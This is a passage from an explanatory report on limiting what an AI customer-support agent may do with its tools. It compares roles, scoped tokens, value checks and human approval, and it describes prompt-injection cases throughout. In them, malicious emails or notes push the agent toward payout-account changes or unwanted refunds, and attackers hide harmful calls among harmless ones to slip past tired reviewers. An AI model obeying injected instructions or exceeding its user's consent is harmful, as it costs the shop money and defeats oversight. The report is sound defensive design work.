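The role and the token don't cover payout changes, and the callback rejects any account that isn't on the shop's list. A callback that only checked whether the number appeared in something the agent had read would accept the attacker's account. *AIRGuard* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a valid email address appears in a document but belongs to an unauthorised recipient. If the agent asks for approval instead, Sam has to notice the change.

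#### The stolen token

The thief contacts the payment company directly, so the shop's role filter, callback and approval screen never run. They would help only if the payment company applied them on its own server. With a scoped token, the thief can only read payments and make refunds, and only until the token expires. If the token is bound to its holder, the thief also needs the agent's key to use it.

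#### The powerful sub-agent

A sub-agent that only needs to look up orders reads a malicious note and tries to issue a refund. Giving the sub-agent its own role without `issue_refund` would block the refund, and so would giving it a token that only allows order lookups. The role doesn't help if the sub-agent inherits the main agent's role, and the token doesn't help if it receives a copy of the main agent's token. The callback blocks refunds above 100 pounds but allows smaller ones, unless it also checks which agent made the call. If the refund needs approval, Sam receives the request and has to know that this sub-agent should never make refunds.

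#### The misleading description

An outside supplier offers a tool called `preview_refund` that actually sends the money. The shop's developer adds it to the role because it looks harmless. The callback receives an order number and an amount below the limit, and Sam approves what looks like a preview. A read-only token can stop the payment if an honest payment company checks it before moving money, but not if the supplier makes the payment with its own credentials or the supplier's server checks the token.

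#### The many small refunds

The agent makes fifty refunds of 90 pounds each. The role and the token permit every one. The callback does too, unless it keeps a running total across all sessions, because otherwise the agent could start again in a new one. Sam sees the refunds one at a time, and each looks reasonable. Better prompts only partly prevent harm spread over several steps. With the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

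#### The harmful request

If Sam asks the agent to send the shop's takings to Sam's own account, the role, the token and the callback each prevent it, but all three allow a 40-pound refund on a friend's undamaged kettle. Approval prevents neither because Sam is the approver, so the shop would need a second person to approve. Michael and Roesner point out that permissions sometimes have to work against the user's wishes. A customer service agent serves many people, and none of them should be able to decide alone what it may do.

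### Harm from combined permitted actions

Combinations of different actions can cause the same problem as repeated refunds. In an example from *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company. It has permission for both actions, and no single permission forbids the result. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measured how often harm came from a series of actions that each looked plausible. The rate averaged 21.0% across models and ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%. Surapani and colleagues name limiting combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

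A check that remembers earlier actions can prevent some of this harm. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) ran a live agent 60 times, and in 22 runs the agent's combined actions went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took the combination into account eliminated the failures.

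Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this by recording where each file came from, so a report made from raw invoices keeps the invoices' restrictions. When the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed". For one agent, blocking both violations and unknown cases reduced the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

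Remembering one run is not always enough for security. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free times in two versions of a week, but in one version a busy period is a confidential interview. If the assistant offers different meeting times because of the interview, its choice leaks information. Neither message looks wrong on its own, because each offers a time when the user is free.

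The researchers express the rule as a condition on any two runs of the agent, t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other ordinary input, and hi is the private information the agent can read. D selects the part of that information the agent may use, such as whether each time is free in the example. The agent's messages are obs, and α selects the details that matter, such as the times offered. If two runs have the same task and the same permitted information, the agent must disclose the same things in both.

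A single run can't break this rule, because it always matches itself. A guard that examines one run at a time and never blocks an innocent run therefore can't detect any violation, however good its model or code. To detect violations, a guard has to compare runs or accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message after the agent reads why the user is busy. None of the six guards the researchers surveyed compares runs. Because agents behave partly at random, even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence of a leak.

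The researchers also showed nine language models an artificial example of such a leak. The models approved almost every action when they judged each one separately, but flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. The proof matters most for subtle leaks of private information. The shop's main financial risks are easier to detect, because checking a running total of refunds doesn't require comparing alternative runs.

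### Staying within a grant but betraying the user's purpose

A system can meet the untrusted-model standard and still let the agent act against its user's wishes. A dishonest customer might persuade the agent to refund an undamaged kettle, and the agent's role, token and 100-pound limit would all allow the refund. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can only estimate whether an action is what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition to check against and the evidence for it, such as the user's feedback, is imperfect. The paper criticises the name of "Verifiable Intent", a standard from Mastercard and Google, because it could lead users and auditors to think this problem has been solved. It suggests that systems instead report their confidence in the estimate to users.

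*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) offers a partial answer. It defines intent by what the user wrote in the trusted conversation, and lets the system's interpretation narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. If Sam asks only for draft replies, the system can withdraw `issue_refund` for that task. If the system misinterprets Sam's request, it may block a proper refund or leave the refund tool available when Sam didn't want it used, but it can't give the agent access to the payout account.

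As the objection shows, the standard doesn't ensure good decisions, but it can still limit the damage from bad ones. If the callback allows refunds of up to 100 pounds each and 500 pounds a day in total, a hijacked agent can cost the shop at most 500 pounds a day in refunds, however persuasive the email. The shop still has to decide whether it can afford that loss.

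## Which method should guard which operation, and at what cost?

A refund limit of 500 pounds a day caps what the shop can lose, but it also blocks proper refunds on a busy day. Every method has drawbacks. Roles, tokens and callbacks take work to set up before the agent starts, while approval takes a little of someone's time for as long as the agent runs.

### What each method costs

| | Roles | Scoped tokens | Callbacks and value rules | Approval of each call |
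|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting-up work | List the tools for each job or task | Choose scopes and connect an authorization server | Write and test a rule for each risky tool | Mark the tools that need approval |
| Delay per call | Negligible | Negligible | Microseconds for a simple rule | Seconds, plus the wait for a person |
| Prompts per day | None | Few, unless the scopes are too narrow | None, unless a rule sends calls to a person | One per call |
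| Proper calls refused | Those that need a tool outside the role | Those outside the scopes | Those outside the limits | 6% to 14% in two experiments |
| Unforeseen tasks | Stop | Stop or request a new scope | Stop if they exceed a limit | A person can judge them |
| Nobody present | Works | Works while the program can renew the token | Works | Waits or fails |
| Who answers for a mistake | The role's author | Whoever granted the scopes | The rule's author | The approver, and whoever designed the prompt |

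A single value rule can be short. In a tutorial from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the condition `context.input.amount < 1000` limits refunds, but the developer also has to save the rule in a file, attach it to a policy engine and run the deployment command twice. AWS can also translate a plain-language sentence into a rule, such as one that lets an agent called "refund-agent" make refunds below $500.

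Keeping a whole set of rules current takes more work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of Anthropic customer stories, describes how engineers at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used to compile lists of approved commands by hand. Anthropic publishes such stories to promote its product, but the complaint matches its earlier account of sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools. Anthropic called them safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

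Checks in code are fast if the rule is simple. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a lookup in a fixed table takes microseconds, while a policy that weighs the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In a session with hundreds of calls, those delays add up, and developers are tempted to skip checks or reuse old results, which attackers can exploit.

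Approving an agent's actions takes the user's attention. Anthropic estimates that developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day because of Claude Code's prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, includes 15 systems with runtime approval, most of which ask the user about individual commands or calls.

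People also refuse calls they should allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants asked to approve each action refused 5.9% of those the task required. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused 8.3% of legitimate requests with an ordinary prompt and 14.2% with the screen that best exposed unsafe requests. Comparable figures for other methods are scarce. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit the rate of wrongly refused calls, even though a system that refused everything would score perfectly on blocking attacks.

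When something goes wrong, the shop needs to know who made the decision. Microsoft recommends giving every agent a named owner who answers for approvals and incidents. Without one, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. Where Sam approved the action, the log names Sam, but Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed an approval from proof that the person understood and intended its effect, and a signature provides only the first. If the screen showed Sam only an account number, its designer shares the blame.

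### The best case for each side

The person who approves a call may know things that no policy author could have written down. Sam may remember that the customer with the broken kettle phoned yesterday and asked for a replacement. Approval also works for a new task, before anyone knows what limits to set. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses an automated reviewer for most work but checks each call himself when an agent touches production systems. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

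Limits set in advance still apply when the user is tired or asleep. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready by morning. It ran under an automated reviewer, and Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands outright. If a user had needed to approve each command, the agent would have stopped at the first prompt.

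The shop can also test a limit before relying on it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends running new policies in a log-only mode, which records whether they would have allowed or blocked live traffic, without blocking any of it. The shop can't test Sam's judgement of next month's emails this way.

The choice therefore depends on whether the shop can describe the harm beforehand. It can for a change of payout account, because no customer's email should ever cause one, but not for a £40 refund on a kettle that may or may not be broken.

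### A worked example: 10,000 calls

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls over several months and 10 of them are harmful. Both counts are illustrative, but the times and catch rates come from the experiments on approval.

If Sam has to approve or reject each of the 10,000 calls, the work takes about 22 hours (10,000 × 142.1/18 seconds) at the pace of the participants who approved 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. Of the 10 harmful calls, Sam would stop 1.4 and miss 8.6 at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's coding study, or stop 6.0 and miss 4.0 at the 59.6% rate in Yan's.

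Now suppose that roles block 6 of the harmful calls and value checks block 2. The program sends Sam only 100 high-risk calls, including the remaining 2 harmful ones. Sam spends 13 minutes reviewing the 100 calls. If Sam catches 17% of the harmful calls, as the coding testers did early in a session, about 1.7 get through.

Almost all of this protection comes from the limits. In 13 minutes of answering prompts, Sam stops only a third of one harmful call on average, and less if Sam answers all 100 in one sitting. But a short list makes a better screen practical. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, 100 decisions take about 55 minutes, compared with 92 hours for all 10,000. If Sam then stopped unsafe calls at the rate in that study (75.8%), only 0.5 harmful calls would get through on average.

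Fewer decisions also mean fewer wrong refusals. If Sam refuses 5.9% of proper calls, asking Sam about every call blocks about 590 of them, compared with 6 on the short list. The 6 doesn't include proper calls that the role and the value checks refuse, and nobody can estimate how many there would be without trying the role and checks on real work. The list may also be longer than 100 calls. An early prototype at Nuro approved routine actions automatically about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. If the shop's program sent Sam a tenth of all calls, reviewing them would take 2.2 hours.

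The result depends most on the assumption that the limits block 8 of the 10 harmful calls. Let B be the number they block, S the number of other harmful calls that reach Sam, and c Sam's catch rate. Together, the limits and Sam stop B + c × S harmful calls. The table compares the number that still get through with the 8.6 and 4.0 that get through when Sam is asked to approve every call.

| Blocked by limits (B) | Reach Sam (S) | Catch rate (c) | Get through | Better than 8.6? | Better than 4.0? |
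|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 17% | 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0 | – | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 17% | 4.2 | yes | no |
| 3 | 7 | 59.6% | 2.8 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 59.6% | 5.2 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | – | 9.0 | no | no |

If Sam is as inattentive as the coding testers, limits that block only 2 of the 10 harmful calls stop more of them than asking Sam to approve every call, even if Sam never sees the other 8. If Sam is as attentive as Yan's participants, the result depends on which calls the program selects for Sam to review. If the limits block 3 harmful calls and Sam's catch rate stays the same, at least 5 of the other 7 must reach Sam for the combination to stop more than approval alone. If all 7 reach Sam, adding limits can only help, because they stop every call they cover and Sam would have missed some of those.

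If Sam's catch rate is the same either way, asking Sam to approve every call therefore works better only when the limits block few harmful calls and many of the others look too ordinary for the program to select. The limits could block at most one of the 10 harmful calls if Sam is inattentive, or five if Sam is attentive. A tool with a misleading name, such as the `preview_refund` that really sends money, would produce harmful calls that look ordinary. The calculation counts every harmful call equally, although one change of payout account could cost far more than ten bad refunds.

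### A policy for the support agent

These considerations suggest the following policy for the shop's four tools.

| Tool | Runs without asking | Needs a person | Never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | The support inbox | – | Other mailboxes |
| `look_up_order` | Orders placed by the customer who wrote | Other customers' orders | Bulk export |
| `issue_refund` | Up to £100, within £500 a day | Larger refunds, and all refunds beyond the daily total | More than the customer paid, or to a different card |
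| `change_payout_account` | – | – | Every call by this agent |

Reading email needs little supervision once the mail provider's token covers only one inbox. Emails can contain instructions from strangers, but the other tools are limited on the assumption that the agent will follow some of them. The restriction on order lookups prevents a customer from collecting other people's addresses. It will sometimes block a legitimate request, such as one from a customer's new email address, so Sam can approve exceptions.

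For refunds, the shop's program fills in the original payment card and checks that the amount is no more than the customer paid, less any earlier refund. Someone who sends a fraudulent email can then get at most the price of something they bought. The payment company should repeat the checks it can make, because a call might reach it without going through the shop's program.

Some of these rules depend on earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains how to write such rules. One example permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour. The shop could similarly require the agent to look up an order before refunding it. Another example forbids transfers once their total over five minutes reaches 3,000, so two transfers of 1,000 go through and a third fails.

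Such a rule can't enforce the shop's daily limit, because the total covers a single session and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent, or a thief with its credentials, could reset the total by starting a new session. AWS warns against relying on its similar limit on the number of calls to stop a determined caller. The shop should therefore keep the running total in its own database or ask the payment company to enforce the limit. There is also a short delay before the system records a finished lookup, so a proper refund that follows immediately may fail.

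The daily limit will delay genuine refunds when a whole batch of kettles is faulty. At 40 pounds each, the thirteenth refund would take the total above 500 pounds and have to wait for Sam. Sam could then approve a limited set of refunds, such as those of up to 40 pounds on that model for the rest of the day. A general "always allow" for `issue_refund` would remove the limit when a dishonest claim could easily go unnoticed among the genuine ones.

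At night, the agent makes small refunds and holds the others. If Sam is away the next day, the held requests go to a second member of staff, and if nobody answers in time, the program refuses them.

Changing the payout account needs no prompt because the agent never has the tool for it, and its token lacks `payouts:write`. The owner changes banks by logging in to the payment company's website, outside any session in which an agent has read customers' email.

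### What AWS and Microsoft recommend

The published guidance matches most of this policy but is stricter about refunds. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and calls for stricter approval of financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Read literally, it would send all thirty of the morning's refunds to Sam. Surapani and colleagues likewise list payments among the actions that need fresh approval from the owner, along with permission changes, deletions, deployments and external messages.

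Yet the same guidance from AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and AWS's sample refund rules allow amounts below $500 or 1,000 without mentioning a reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* includes a "notify" tier between actions that run freely and actions that need approval, in which medium-risk actions go ahead while a person is kept informed. Small refunds fit this tier if the shop treats the 500 pounds as an acceptable loss and sends Sam a list each morning. The fit is imperfect because AWS reserves approval for irreversible actions as well as high-risk ones, and a refund is hard to recover.

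AWS also advises that the program use fixed rules to sort calls into tiers, because an email that misleads the agent could also persuade a language model that a call is low-risk. Standing approvals should cover a specific command, set of values or resource, and should never cover the riskiest operations. These limits would exclude the `python:*` permissions that many Claude Code users wrote.

Microsoft's guidance calls for extra approval for deletion, export and changes of privilege. It doesn't mention refunds, but under its advice to separate reading from writing, the agent would read the inbox without permission to issue refunds and receive that permission temporarily when a complaint needed one. This would add little protection if an email could trigger the change of role, since the value limits would still provide most of the protection. Microsoft's advice to examine permissions in combination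 is more useful here, because reading strangers' email and issuing refunds are ordinary tasks on their own and the risk comes from having one agent do both.

If the shop later gives the agent a tool for sending replies, AWS would require approval to use it. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health independently kept manual review for messages to other people while automating most other work. The agent could save its replies as drafts for Sam to read and send together.

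### What current platforms already provide

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues test their seven requirements on three reference configurations. The first uses MCP servers and OAuth within a single organisation. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's managed service for running agents. In the third, an agent in one company hands work to an agent in another. The researchers assembled this one as an illustration because they found no documented example.

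| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a verified chain of principals | partial | substantial | none |
| Delegate authority explicitly | substantial | partial | none |
| Narrow authority at each handover | none | none | none |
| Limit what combined information can reveal | none | none | none |
| Let authority expire or be withdrawn | substantial | substantial | none |
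| Check each call outside the model | substantial | substantial | none |
| Keep tamper-resistant records | partial | substantial | none |

The ratings come from specifications and product documents, not from tests of working systems. They show that an organisation can buy a good deal of protection ready-made if it controls the whole system. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main weakness is that the credential passed between components doesn't describe the task. For example, when one agent on Bedrock calls another, it uses the permissions of its role rather than a narrower set granted for the task.

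The shop's arrangement is closest to MCP with OAuth. None of the three configurations checks argument values by itself, so a 4,000-pound refund would still go through. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining MCP's scopes, a managed platform's identities and logs, and a separate check on each call's values. AWS now sells such a check. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it runs outside the agent's code, so security and compliance staff can change the rules themselves.

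Where a check runs affects what it can catch. Surapani and colleagues trace what happens when a calendar invitation instructs an assistant to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an external address, but has no record that the request came from an invitation. A check in the program that runs the agent can have that record, but a sub-agent might bypass it by calling the email service directly. The shop likewise needs checks in both places, because its own program has a record of which email prompted a refund, and the payment company can stop calls that bypass that program.

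### Will Sam read the rare prompts?

Under this policy, Sam receives a few prompts a day, each about an unusual refund. The main objection is that people may approve even rare prompts out of habit. Several findings support this objection, including that the coding testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had much reason to be tired.

Yan's experiment tests more directly whether sparing people routine prompts makes them more careful. For one group, an automated reviewer removed the prompts for 8 routine actions, so 7 of the remaining 10 prompts were for overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people who were asked about every action. The group with the reviewer approved slightly more of the overreach. However, the experiment lasted only one simulated day, so it can't show what happens after weeks of needless prompts.

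People also miss threats that they know are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and over some 40,000 plays, players missed a third of them on average. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, so they did much better when the danger was easy to recognise. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything. Players had no real files at stake, so this is weak evidence about behaviour at work.

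Other evidence suggests that fewer prompts do help. The coding testers did worse after 50 prompts, and Claude Code users see plans less often than permission prompts but reject them far more often. Neither finding proves that the number of prompts was the cause.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what tiredness could do. The simulated reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable:

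r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action and ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, reliability falls to its minimum of 20% after 65 reviews. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's tiredness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system asked about most routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When the system asked about only a quarter of routine actions, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless ones.

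The simulation's formula makes too many prompts harmful by design, so the results can't show that real people behave this way. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study. Even the best setting sent nearly two thirds of actions to the reviewer, because the automatic check was poor at judging a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions. These results therefore don't support asking about only 1% of calls.

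Showing people fewer prompts probably prevents some of the decline in their attention, but it doesn't make them good reviewers. The content of the prompts seems to matter more than their number, since the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals. Sam's few prompts should therefore show the order, the price paid, earlier refunds and the customer's complaint.

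When the shop can delay an action, a waiting period gives Sam another chance to cancel it. Yan suggests a short countdown, and the shop could also hold the morning's refunds until noon.

The shop can measure Sam's attention the way Anthropic measured its testers' attention, by occasionally showing a prompt for an obviously improper refund that the program will never send. If Sam approves most of these, the prompt protects very little, and the shop should block the agent from making large refunds and have staff make them by hand.
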